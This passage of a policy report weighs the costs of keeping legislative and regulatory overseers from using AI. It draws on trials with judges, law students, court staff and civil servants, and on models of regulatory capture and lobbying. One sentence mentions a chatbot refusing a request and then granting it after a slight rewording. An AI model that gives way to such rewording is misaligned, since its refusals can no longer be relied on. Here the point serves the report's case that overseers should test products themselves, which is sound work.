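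The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, to three groups. The largest group, with 1,197 judges, got JudgeGPT and a course on using it in court work. A second group of 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The control group of 182 took the general course but did not get JudgeGPT. The academy asked for the uneven split because so many judges wanted the JudgeGPT course.

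That course took nine hours of evening lectures over three weeks, plus assignments. Judges who took it logged in about 56 more times than the control group and sent 212 more prompts, compared with 10 and 25 for judges who had the tool but only the general course. The targeted training also led judges to use the tool more to improve and summarise text and less for open legal questions, where its answers are more likely to be made up and take longer to check. Judges sought information in nearly 60% of all prompts. In about a fifth, they handed over more substantial work, such as working out the right decision or writing the reasoning.

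Districts where more judges had taken the targeted course resolved more cases. In the median district, where about 20% of judges had taken it, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total.

This figure comes from comparing districts rather than the three groups of judges, because Pakistan publishes court statistics by district. The researchers compared how districts changed after March 2024, when the first group began its training, according to the share of judges in that group. The available data stopped at the end of 2024, before the control group and the access-only group had started their courses. Chance decided which enrolled judges trained first, but enrolling was voluntary, so a high share may partly reflect judges' enthusiasm for reform. The method accounts for lasting differences between districts, but not for a local drive to clear the backlog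 that happened to begin in the same year.

The gain is also surprisingly large for the amount of use. If the trained fifth of judges produced all of it, each must have resolved about 32% more cases (6.3 ÷ 0.2), or about 36 extra a month for a typical participant, who decides 115. Yet trained judges sent about five prompts a week. Those prompts could save a few hours if they shortened the writing of long judgments, but a third more cases is a lot to expect from them. The course may have helped in other ways, or something else may have changed in those districts. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the estimate stood out from the results the researchers got by reshuffling the assignments 1,000 times. The trial is good evidence that output rose, but weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the whole rise.

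The extra speed did not visibly make the judges careless. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, too small and uncertain a change to call an improvement. These appeals were within the district courts. Reversals by higher courts will take years to appear. To assess the writing, the researchers used a GPT model to compare opinions by the same judge from before and after the training period. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of pairs from trained judges and 42% of pairs from the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's ratings 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The opinions' length, readability and number of arguments barely changed. Judges submitted these opinions through the course, so they may have picked good ones.

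This is the best evidence that overseers in general produce less when they work without AI. But it comes from an overloaded court system with little research or drafting support. Legislative drafting also differs from a trial judge's work of applying existing law to one dispute, because the text must work in disputes nobody has thought of yet.

### Faster and better legal writing

Quality is easier to compare in trials with law students, because everyone works on the same tasks. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and unevenly.

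Newer tools did better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a research tool that draws on legal sources. The trial ran in October and early November 2024, according to its registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*. Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan's law magazine, reports that each of 127 students completed six tasks, two with each tool and two without AI. The tasks included drafting a contract, writing to a client and analysing a complaint.

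Both tools improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of employment research, gives the time savings as 12% to 37%. Taking 37% less time at the same quality would raise output per hour by 59%, so the highest productivity figures must also reflect better work. The reasoning model deepened the students' analysis, and Vincent AI did not increase the number of invented facts or sources. Schwarcz and colleagues disclose that two law firms and two law schools paid for the study, and that the AI companies gave free access but no money.

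The tools did especially well on persuasive letters and analysing complaints. Writing persuasive letters is closer to an advocate's job than to a legislative drafter's. The trial is therefore at least as strong evidence that advocates gain from AI as it is that overseers would.

Another trial suggests that the benefit depends on when a lawyer starts using AI. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports on about 100 students who had to extract a legal rule from a set of sources. Those with AI did 50% to 70% better and finished sooner. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the students had up to 75 minutes for five sources, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning*, a blog post by a consultant who had commented on the draft paper.

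At the end of the exercise, every student had 20 minutes to revise a memo with AI. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. This result is a concern for an experienced drafting office, since most of its drafts presumably start out strong. AI could help its attorneys when they are learning an unfamiliar area of law, but could make a finished clause worse if they ask a chatbot to polish it.

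### Checking a text and writing one

When Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, amended the Gambling Tax Act in December 2025, it missed a small omission that a member of the public later found with an AI tool. Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax* (2026) explains that one clause applied a 5.5% tax to "skill games" as defined in another clause. The provisions for 2026 left out games of chance, so online casinos owed nothing from 1 January. The sentence read normally and its cross-reference led to a real definition, so a reader had to ask which games were missing to catch the mistake.

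Legislators approved a correction in February, to take effect on 1 March. SBC News' *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole* (2026) estimated that about €4 million was at risk, which matches two months at the €2 million a month reported elsewhere.

Accounts differ on who noticed the error first. Stokel-Walker credits the citizen's tool, while SoloAzar's *Estonia Faces Revenue Loss After Tax Law Error Leaves Online Casinos Untaxed* (2026) reports that Aivar Kokk, a member of parliament's finance committee, first alerted the public broadcaster, ERR. Kokk said the problem had already come up in committee. If so, somebody had noticed it before the law took effect, and no tool can help if parliament ignores a warning. The parliament's administration learned of the error from an ERR article a week after its discovery, according to SBC News. The administration later dismissed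 an official who had made a mistake while processing the bill, and said that other circumstances also played a part. ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup* reports that finance minister Jürgen Ligi blamed the legislators.

A checking tool's mistakes usually do less harm than a writing tool's. If a checker misses an error, the bill is no worse than before, as long as staff still read it just as carefully. If it raises a false alarm, someone loses a few minutes. Suppose it raises 20 warnings about a bill, 19 of them false, and each takes ten minutes to check. The office loses a little over three hours on the false alarms, and the other warning might save €4 million. When a writing tool leaves something out of a draft, a person has to notice that it is missing.

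*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County that measured how much AI helps with checking. When a person sued over a debt does not respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but it must first confirm that the file meets the legal requirements. Staff at the Los Angeles court review up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor. They found that the court should have refused the request in 4% of cases and awarded less in 10%, and that 32% contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct first.

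The team built an assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the file. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The gains were largest for requirements that meant searching through many pages, where errors fell by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The students had more time than the court's staff do, so a hurried office might gain more.

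Each of these requirements has a definite answer, which the reviewer can confirm by looking at the highlighted passage. Much of the checking in a drafting office is similar, such as confirming that a section number exists or that a term matches its definition. The Italian Chamber of Deputies is backing a tool called GENAI4LEX-B that checks bills against drafting standards, among other uses.

Open legal questions are harder. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defence lawyers put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents its user supplies. They had given it relevant briefs, but 66% of the answers had problems, including invented material, missing points and misunderstandings of the legal context. This fits the Pakistani course's advice to avoid such questions.

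### Minutes saved and work done

The most quoted figure for office work comes from a British trial of Microsoft's Copilot, which ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Twelve public bodies gave licences to 20,000 employees, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which would come to 13 working days a year. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) bases the 26 minutes on users' own estimates. Users chose a range, and analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the top range, "more than an hour", as 60 minutes.

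Only 7,115 people answered the survey, and they were probably keener on Copilot than those who didn't. Of those who answered, 2% said they had never used Copilot, while usage data showed that about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The measures differ, but the gap suggests that people who had lost interest in Copilot also skipped the survey. Policy teams, whose work is closest to an overseer's, found that Copilot struggled with nuance and conflicting sources.

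The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve bodies, studied its own users more closely. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, and it is often contrasted with the 26-minute figure. But the evaluators collected little data on productivity because measuring it was, they said, not a key aim, so the result leaves open whether productivity rose. The pilot also covered the same months and the same product as the larger trial, so it does not update that trial's findings.

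Its figures for individual tasks are more useful. The department asked staff to keep a diary of each use, then deducted time spent on output they threw away or on jobs they did only because they had Copilot. After these deductions, Copilot still saved 1.3 hours on drafting a document, but its saving on editing fell from 1.7 hours to 0.4. Scheduling took 0.6 hours longer with Copilot. Deducting the extra jobs can understate the benefit, since editing a briefing that would otherwise have gone out unedited may be worth the time. The diaries also rely on guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI.

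The department also watched 11 people at work, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others, and scored higher for accuracy and quality. The Copilot users were slower and less accurate on a spreadsheet task. They made slides faster but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for the others. Eleven people are too few for firm conclusions, but the variation between tasks is a good reason to distrust a single average. Legal and policy staff told interviewers that Copilot was of limited use to them, and one said that with legal text "it's important that every word is right".

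In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, criticised the wider evidence on AI productivity in the public sector. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reports the institute's finding that most studies count time or money saved and ignore whether services improve. The institute also objected to industry involvement, selective use of good results and a lack of studies that follow users over time. It wants researchers to report error rates, and ranges as well as headline numbers. One reason to report ranges is that staff in its earlier study of AI transcription differed widely in how long they spent checking transcripts, according to Global Government Forum's *Measuring up*, so the same tool could save one person an hour and another very little.

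Saved time matters to an overseer only if it goes to work that would not otherwise have been done, such as reading another clause. Some of the department's staff used the time for strategic work, and others used it for training or a lunchtime walk. A walk benefits the employee but does not help an overseer keep up with a trade group.

### Text that goes out in an office's name

Published summaries and regulations have to be more accurate than internal notes. The Congressional Research Service has a backlog of bill summaries and tested whether AI could write them. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee on 25 June 2026 that less than 3% of the AI summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that the test covered six models and about 1,000 bills over two years. According to Legis1, a legislative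 information service, the models produced 3,000 summaries, so fewer than 90 passed.

These numbers are hard to interpret because neither report names the models. The service ran its tests over two years, so some of the models could have been out of date by the time of the hearing. Testing all six models on all 1,000 bills would have produced 6,000 summaries, so the service probably tested some models on only some of the bills. The pass rate also does not measure how much work a failed summary needed. The tool might still save time if an analyst could repair most of them in ten minutes, but it would save almost none if each repair meant rereading the whole bill.

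Without AI, many of these bills would have no summary. Donfried said the service mainly needs help with bills that never reach the floor. It could publish rough AI summaries of those with a warning label, but members rely on the service because they do not have to check its work. Members may turn to other tools anyway. Committee chair Bryan Steil said at the same hearing that Representative Keith Self's office had built its own AI tool to summarise bills, according to the Committee on House Administration.

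The service is still using and testing AI. Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that the service had divided summarising into steps, and that AI could help with an early one, identifying which bills are heading to the floor so that analysts summarise those first. The service already uses AI to write code for graphics and to analyse public comments on regulations. It plans to compare five tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, in the 2027 fiscal year.

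In 2025, New Zealand's drafting office also tested AI on first drafts of the notes that explain a bill clause by clause. The notes aren't part of the law itself, so an error in them can mislead a reader but doesn't change anyone's legal duties.

The US federal government plans to use Google's Gemini to speed up deregulation, partly by drafting the text that supports new rules, according to Daniel Cohen, an attorney at the Department of Transportation. ProPublica first reported the plan. To make or repeal a rule, an agency must normally publish a proposal, consider public comments and explain its decision. A court can strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency skips required steps or gives poor reasons. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Stokel-Walker that casual use of AI could expose rules to this kind of challenge.

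Saving time on the supporting text can be risky because judges look there for the agency's reasons, even though the text binds nobody. If Gemini supplies a justification that no official weighed, or misses an objection that a commenter raised, the government's lawyers will have to defend the result in court. A defeat could take up far more of the agency's time than the drafting saved. Wallach's warning is a prediction, and it applies most to agencies that skip necessary work. An agency that used AI to find every serious objection in the comments, and then had its staff answer them, might be safer in court than before.

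### How far results from older models hold

Almost all these trials used models now well out of date. JudgeGPT ran on the GPT-4 family, and the British Copilot trial and *AI-Powered Lawyering* both date from late 2024. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest model named in any of the student trials, had two successors by the time Midwest Frontier AI wrote about the results.

Findings that AI cannot do something tend to become outdated fastest. AI improved students' work only slightly in the GPT-4 trial but substantially in the later one with o1-preview. A more recent model might well pass the Polish exam or satisfy the Congressional Research Service far more often, so neither result is a good reason for a permanent ban. The better trials are also more likely to understate than overstate the gains from current tools, at least on the same tasks.

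Findings that depend on how people behave should hold for longer than findings that depend on how good the model is. Judges without targeted training hardly used a tool they had for free, and a better model would not by itself teach them when to use it. A model also can't account for what a sponsor wants if nobody has supplied that information, though a good one might request it.

The time spent checking may not fall as fast as the number of errors. Suppose the research service's result were reversed, so that 97% of 3,000 summaries passed and 90 failed. An analyst who had to guarantee every summary would still have to check all 3,000, unless something marked the 90 that failed. Better models therefore help most where an office can tolerate a few errors or find them without rereading everything.

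### What abstaining costs, task by task

The estimates below assume tools at least as good as those in the trials and staff who know how to use them.

| Task | Likely cost of doing it without AI | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a text against fixed requirements | About a quarter more speed, and some errors missed | Worledge and colleagues |
| Learning an unfamiliar area of law from sources | Substantially weaker first analysis | Minnesota Law |
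| Summarising reports for internal use | Probably large, but measured on very few people | Department for Business and Trade |
| Improving and summarising one's own judgments | Some output, of uncertain size | Mehmood and colleagues |
| Writing routine emails | Almost nothing | Department for Business and Trade |
| Publishing bill summaries in the office's name | Little with the models tested, perhaps more now | FedScoop |
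| Writing the operative text of a bill | Unknown | No direct trial |

A total ban gives up the gains in the upper rows to avoid the risks in the lower ones. How much the House drafters would lose depends on how they spend their time. Suppose they spend a quarter of it checking references, definitions and fit with existing law, and a tool cuts that part by 25.9%, as in the California trial. They would save about 6.5% of their time overall. To save 10%, they would need to spend about 39% of their time on such checks. To save the 17% that would offset the extra work in the earlier example, they would need to spend nearly two-thirds of their time on checks, or the tool would have to help with the writing too.

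## Technical depth and first-hand knowledge of AI

Critics of AI-free rules argue that overseers who don't use AI will understand the industries they govern less well. A lawyer can check a bill's cross-references without knowing much about its subject, but deciding what the bill should require of a bank or an AI company takes more knowledge. Whether the critics are right depends on what the overseers don't know, because AI can supply only some kinds of knowledge.

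### Three things an overseer may not know

The CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill led by Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would make AI companies build "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). An aide working on a bill like this might start by asking how software estimates a user's age and how often it gets the age wrong. This is general technical knowledge that anyone can find in published research and a chatbot can explain in a few minutes. A specialist on the committee's staff could explain it too, but the aide might have to wait longer for the answer.

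The aide might also want to know how many children already use a particular chatbot, and how many parents have switched on its existing controls. Only the company has these figures. A model without them can only produce a guess, and a convincing guess may do more harm than admitting that the figures are unknown. The committee has to ask the company for them, and may have to compel an answer.

Finally, the aide may not know how easily a thirteen-year-old can get around a family account by opening a second one. That kind of practical knowledge comes from using a product or watching other people use it.

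An AI-free rule makes general knowledge slower to acquire and can keep overseers from becoming familiar with AI products, but it doesn't affect access to private facts, which are often the hardest to get. According to a passage quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), knowledge of an industry is usually scattered among many firms, may be latent and soon goes out of date. A regulator needs more of this knowledge when the industry is complex or the regulation prescribes in detail what firms must do.

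### McCarty's model of a complex industry

The political scientist Nolan McCarty modelled how this dependence affects regulation in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). The model has four main elements:

1. A legislature decides whether to give an agency the power to regulate a firm.
2. The firm knows what different policies would do. The agency does not, and finds it very hard to build expertise of its own.
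3. The firm decides how much to invest in regulating itself.
4. The agency can learn about the effects of policy only by monitoring what the firm does to regulate itself.

McCarty's main result is that outcomes move closer to what the firm wants as policy becomes more complex. In the model, the firm also invests less in regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. A tough agency may therefore have less to learn from.

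A simpler calculation, which leaves out monitoring and self-regulation, shows why complexity favours the firm. Suppose policy outcomes lie on a line, with the public's best outcome at 0 and the firm's at b. A rule r produces the outcome r + e, where e stands for everything about the industry that the agency doesn't know. The average of e is zero, and its variance V is larger in more complex industries. The firm knows e exactly. The damage to the public is the square of the outcome's distance from 0.

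If the agency writes the rule itself, its best choice is r = 0, and the expected damage is V. If it defers to the firm, the firm picks the rule that leads to b, and the damage is b². If b is 4, the damage from deferring is 16 whatever the value of V. The agency therefore does better to write its own imperfect rule in a simple industry with V = 9, and to defer in a complex one with V = 25. Even an honest and diligent regulator would defer in the complex industry, because its own rule would harm the public more.

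### Which part an AI-free rule changes

The agency's ignorance, V, has a general part and a private part. Suppose 9 of the 25 points come from missing general knowledge and 16 from missing private facts. Suppose also that AI would remove two-thirds of the general part, and a law requiring the firm to report its data would remove two-thirds of the private part.

| What the agency has | Remaining V | Better choice | Damage |
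|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | Defer | 16 |
| AI only | 19 | Defer | 16 |
| The firm's data only | 14.3 | Write its own rule | 14.3 |
| Both | 8.3 | Write its own rule | 8.3 |

With these invented numbers, an AI-free rule makes no difference while the agency lacks the firm's data, since it will defer anyway. Once the agency has the data, the same rule leaves it 6 points worse off. If the two parts were swapped, with 16 points general and 9 private, AI alone would bring V down to 14.3 and the agency would no longer need to defer. So working without AI hurts agencies most when the facts in their field are public but hard to understand, or when they already have strong powers to demand data.

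An AI-free rule doesn't change b, the distance between what the firm wants and what the public needs. But using AI might change the agency's view of b if the agency asks a developer's chatbot to explain how the law should treat that developer. The firm's own use of AI can raise V by making its business harder to follow, whatever the agency decides about its own tools.

AI is only one way to reduce V. In *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, McCarty (2013) recounts that after the financial crisis of 2007, some reformers wanted to break up large banks and limit the products they could sell, which would have left regulators with a simpler industry. Others wanted to keep the industry's structure and strengthen the agencies, and the Dodd-Frank reforms largely did this. An agency can also hire people who already know the industry. In *Going Into Government*, Hübert, Rezaee and Colner (2021) built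 a formal model in which recruiting from a special interest can reduce that interest's influence, because the government becomes better able to make policy itself.

### Financial supervisors and the firms they supervise

Finance has the best figures on how far overseers lag behind an industry in using AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 130 central banks and other financial authorities and 352 firms between October 2025 and January 2026. The firms were 203 financial technology companies and 149 traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. The report counted adoption as advanced if an organisation was "scaling" AI or "transforming" itself with it. By that measure, adoption was advanced at 40% of firms and 19% of authorities (rounded up to 20% in the report).

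The gap was similar for newer tools. About 52% of firms were at least piloting AI agents, compared with 28% of authorities. For generative AI, which writes text or code, the figures were 71% and 52%.

The overall ratio hides a large difference between rich and poor countries, which appears when the report's counts are split by economy.

| Share with advanced AI adoption | Firms | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
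| Advanced economies | 51% | 33% |
| Emerging and developing economies | 32% | 10% |
| All | 40% | 19% |

In advanced economies the authorities are at about two-thirds of the firms' level, and elsewhere they are at less than a third. A supervisor that mostly oversees banks faces a smaller gap than the overall one, because only 30% of traditional institutions were advanced, compared with 47% of fintechs.

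The scale may also exaggerate the gap between firms and authorities. Its top stage, "transforming", meant that AI was changing an organisation's strategy and competitive advantage, but central banks have no competitors. Without that stage, the gap narrows to 26% of firms against 18% of authorities. Participation was voluntary and organisations rated themselves, so firms keen on AI may have been more likely to answer and to rate themselves generously.

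Very few of these authorities were abstaining from AI. Only 8% reported little or no adoption, and 40% were still exploring it. When asked what held them back, 48% named a lack of training, 47% a lack of talent and 45% inadequate technology. Lifting an AI-free rule would not solve any of these problems. The survey is therefore good evidence of a capability gap in finance, but it provides little evidence about the disadvantages of abstaining. It did not measure whether authorities with more AI supervised better, and 63% of the authorities found the value of AI hard to measure.

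Many authorities also lack basic facts about how firms use AI. Only 24% collect data on the industry's AI adoption, and 43% have no plans to start within two years, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. To find out how many banks let an AI agent approve loans, for example, an authority without this data has to ask the banks. S&P Global, a financial data company, considers data the main obstacle to supervisors' own use of AI, because they generally lack the detailed, real-time figures that firms have.

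Sometimes the firm itself doesn't know whether its AI is biased. About two-thirds of the firms in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey were not monitoring their AI for bias or discrimination. A supervisor could demand these firms' records and still learn nothing about either problem, unless it first required the firms to test for them.

### Where US federal agencies use AI

US federal agencies have adopted AI quickly but unevenly. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than the year before and about five times the 2023 total. Agencies with more than 15,000 employees accounted for 76% of these uses, while eleven agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees reported a total of 60, or 2%.

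Small agencies look less backward when their size is considered. Those eleven have at most 11,000 employees combined, so they reported at least five uses per 1,000 staff. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported roughly 370 uses but has more than 400,000 employees, or less than one use per 1,000. A count of uses is a crude measure, because one use may be a chatbot for a whole department and another a single statistics program. Some agencies listed ordinary programming languages, occasionally more than once. The Defense Department does not have to report its uses.

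Many uses are in back-office work. Others support the services an agency provides, such as processing benefits at the Social Security Administration, health care at Veterans Affairs and law enforcement at the Justice Department, where 170 uses, or 54%, are in that category. An agency may learn a good deal about running AI from these uses, but it doesn't learn what a drug company or a chatbot developer knows about its own product.

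Using AI also doesn't guarantee that an agency understands it. Contractors helped build 72% of the deployed systems whose builder is identified in the inventories. More than 85% of the deployed systems that agencies classed as high-impact lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages their risks. Between the start of 2025 and the Brookings report in April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. An agency can buy a system without employing anyone who could question its supplier, so it may report many uses of AI and still have little technical depth.

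### Whether regulators of AI have to use it

Kovacevich, of the industry-funded Chamber of Progress, complained to NPR that lawmakers are writing rules for technology that many of them have never used. Some legislators agree. One House Democrat told Otterbein and colleagues that anyone overseeing AI has to use it regularly, and Senator John Hickenlooper, who uses it "for everything", could not believe that some senators don't. Pallone replied with the comparison to heroin.

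Pallone's comparison works well for the decision whether to regulate. Overdose figures show that heroin is dangerous, and an official's personal experience could add little to them. Personal use also reveals little about rare harms from AI. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000, a legislator who has had 200 conversations has an 18% chance of having seen it. A service with 100 million conversations a day would give such advice 100,000 times a day. A senator who asks for summaries of bills will also never have the kind of conversation that a lonely teenager has with a chatbot late at night.

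The comparison is weaker for deciding how to regulate. Kovacevich is right that AI has benefits a clumsy law could destroy, but people can learn about benefits second-hand too. Officials who approve morphine for pain read the trials and listen to doctors and patients, without taking the drug first.

Personal use has a more modest benefit. It helps overseers think of the right questions and notice when an answer is incomplete. A legislator who has seen a chatbot refuse a request and then grant it after a slight rewording will not be satisfied by a company's testimony that its model refuses such requests.

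Overseers also need to have used the right product. Senator Tim Kaine said the only AI he was familiar with was a tool that tries to summarise email chains and often gets them wrong. Someone who judged AI by that tool would badly underestimate what AI can do. Senate staff have better chatbots but still no agents, which are at the centre of the regulatory debate. Being allowed to use AI also doesn't make staff familiar with it. Wilson told Tews that Congress had approved tools without providing much training, and that some staff had still never used them.

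### Whether use breeds sympathy

Regular users do learn about AI's failures. Schatz told the news site NOTUS that he is careful with AI because it is wrong more often than people are. Many congressional aides know that chatbots sometimes invent bills, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and some have set limits for themselves. Representative Cleo Fields's press secretary uses Claude to find a reporter's email address but not to write to the reporter, and never to produce anything in Fields's name.

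But familiarity might also make overseers more sympathetic to the companies. Scholars of regulation have a similar worry about officials who spend years dealing with an industry. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes "cultural capture", James Kwak's term for regulators coming to share an industry's assumptions, perhaps without noticing. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, expressed an early version of the idea in an 1892 letter advising a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission. He predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things."

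Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have often quoted as proof that railroads captured the commission, proves only what Olney expected. To show capture, they require evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately helped to cause the shift. No evidence of that quality seems to exist for legislators who use chatbots. Capture would also have to work differently in their case, because an aide can like Claude without ever meeting anyone from Anthropic.

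Some heavy users of AI are still willing to regulate it. Schatz is leading the CHATBOT Act. Representative Don Beyer, who went back to university to study machine learning and prefers Claude, calls himself an "AI optimist". Yet MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action* reports that he opposed President Trump's order against state AI laws and said it would be irresponsible not to let states try until Congress acts. However, these two examples don't show how using AI affects the average member of Congress.

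Surveys don't help much with that. Penta Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff (Currier, 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*, quoting Axios). The Axios article of the same title (2026) reports that 69% of Republicans used AI daily, compared with 57% of Democrats, and that 5% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats avoided it. If Republicans turn out to favour lighter rules, daily use could be a cause, but many of them would oppose regulating a new industry anyway, and members who already like AI are more likely to use it.

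The financial survey allows a rough comparison of groups with different amounts of AI experience. Only 21% of AI vendors, who know the products best, named consumer protection and bias as a top risk, compared with 41% of authorities, but vendors also have a commercial reason to worry less. Firms that use AI were more concerned than authorities about the loss of human oversight. Traditional institutions were the most concerned (60%, compared with 42% of authorities) even though they use AI less than fintechs do, so concern does not simply rise or fall with use.

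We could learn more from a trial. POPVOX Foundation already trains congressional staff office by office, so it could choose at random which offices go first. Before training the rest, it could compare the two groups' questions at hearings and the amendments they propose. Sympathy would matter most for rules that affect the tools staff depend on, such as limits on office chatbots. It would matter less for whether children get family accounts, since an aide who relies on Copilot has little personal stake in that.

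Overseers can also become familiar with AI without using it in their official work. A regulator could keep AI out of its drafting and decisions and still have staff spend an afternoon each month trying to break the products it oversees, on computers that hold no official data. A Senate committee writing rules about AI agents could let its staff try one the same way.

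## Reliance on lobbyists and companies for information

An overseer who runs short of time or knowledge can go without the information, ask in-house staff, or accept free help from lobbyists and companies. Critics of rules that bar overseers from using AI expect overseers to accept the help and adopt the framing that comes with it. The critics' case depends mostly on this prediction, because a trade group that works three times as fast as a committee does harm only if its speed changes what the committee does. Scholars have studied this kind of dependence for decades, but the overseers they studied lacked staff rather than AI.

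### Help for legislators who already agree

Lobbyists mostly lobby legislators who already agree with them, as Hall and Deardorff (2006) pointed out in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. Two rival theories imply that they should instead concentrate on legislators who might switch sides. In the exchange theory, which people who distrust lobbyists often assume, lobbyists trade campaign money for votes. In the persuasion theory, they pass on selected information to change legislators' minds.

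The theories that lobbying is an exchange of money for votes and that it is persuasion both have other problems. By one estimate that Hall and Deardorff cite, farm groups needed only $180 in extra contributions to win a vote on a 1985 farm bill, which is suspiciously cheap. Legislators also regularly consult think tanks that have no campaign money to give. And if lobbying were only persuasion, it would be odd for lobbyists to write long reports for a legislator who only has to vote yes or no and already hears from colleagues, party leaders and constituents.

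In Hall and Deardorff's explanation, legislators care about more issues than their staff have time to handle, while a lobbyist specialises in a few. The lobbyist therefore gives an allied legislator an information subsidy, which consists of policy analysis, political intelligence (such as which colleagues are wavering) and labour (such as drafting a speech). The subsidy lets the legislator do more without changing the legislator's aims.

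Suppose an office has 40 staff hours a week and spends 8 of them on air pollution. If a lobbyist's finished speech saves the staff 10 hours, an office that keeps dividing its time the same way will put 2 of those hours into air pollution and 8 into everything else. The lobbyist would rather offer help that the office can use only by working on air pollution too. If the lobbyist adds an hour of work for every hour the staff spend on air pollution, each staff hour yields two hours of work, so the office might raise its own time on the issue from 8 hours to 12. Air pollution then gets 24 hours of work, and everything else falls from 32 to 28. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles this matching arrangement, although how much the other issues lose depends on how willing the legislator is to neglect them.

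Hall and Miler apply the theory to legislators who challenge decisions by government agencies. Watching an agency takes a lot of work and brings a legislator few rewards, so lobbyists do some of it. Agencies are therefore likely to face the most scrutiny when an organised group objects to what they did.

Under the theory, lobbyists should still try to change a legislator's vote when the legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt, but these conditions rarely occur together.

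This account only partly supports the critics of AI-free rules. An ally who accepts a lobbyist's memo already shares its general aim, so the memo does little to change the ally's beliefs. Issues without well-funded lobbyists are harmed because they get less of the office's time, even though nobody has been bribed or fooled. A lobbyist's framing can still affect the details. A legislator and a gas company may both want cheaper heating but disagree about which homes a subsidy should cover, and a busy aide may keep the company's definition of eligible homes without noticing the difference. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists have more reason to mislead allies who share their goal but disagree about the particular policy.

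### How an AI gap could pull on an office's time

A small extension of the theory covers the case where only lobbyists use AI. Let k be the work an office gets from one hour of staff time, and m the work a lobbyist adds to each hour the office spends on the lobbyist's issue. An hour on that issue yields k + m and an hour on anything else yields k, so the office gets 1 + m/k times as much work per hour on the lobbyist's issue.

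An office produces k units of work per staff hour on its own, and a lobbyist's help adds m units when the office works on the lobbyist's issue. If k and m are both 1, an hour spent on the lobbied issue produces twice as much as an hour spent on an issue without a lobbyist. If AI triples the lobbyist's contribution and the office does not use AI, the hour produces four times as much. If the office also adopts AI and triples its own output, the ratio returns to two. The office's incentive to spend time on lobbied issues therefore depends on m/k, which is a form of the capability gap.

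Adopting AI does not remove the pull in this example, but it triples what the office can do on issues that no lobbyist cares about. The time the office gains comes without conditions, so it can use that time for its own priorities.

The example leaves out the time staff spend checking the lobbyist's contribution. If a chatbot's draft saves an aide one hour but takes a lawyer two hours to check, m is negative. The example also leaves out how lobbyists may respond to an office's new tools. Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will favour their most productive allies, because the same help achieves more with them. They had committee leaders in mind, but an office that can turn a memo into an amendment in ten minutes would be attractive for the same reason.

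### Information capture

A US agency that proposes a rule must consider every comment it receives, and the law sets no limit on how much anyone can send. Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that this lets the best-funded participants gain control of a rule through the volume of what they submit. Courts, by contrast, limit the length of appeal briefs, sometimes specifying even the margins and font size, and a trial judge can exclude evidence that would waste time.

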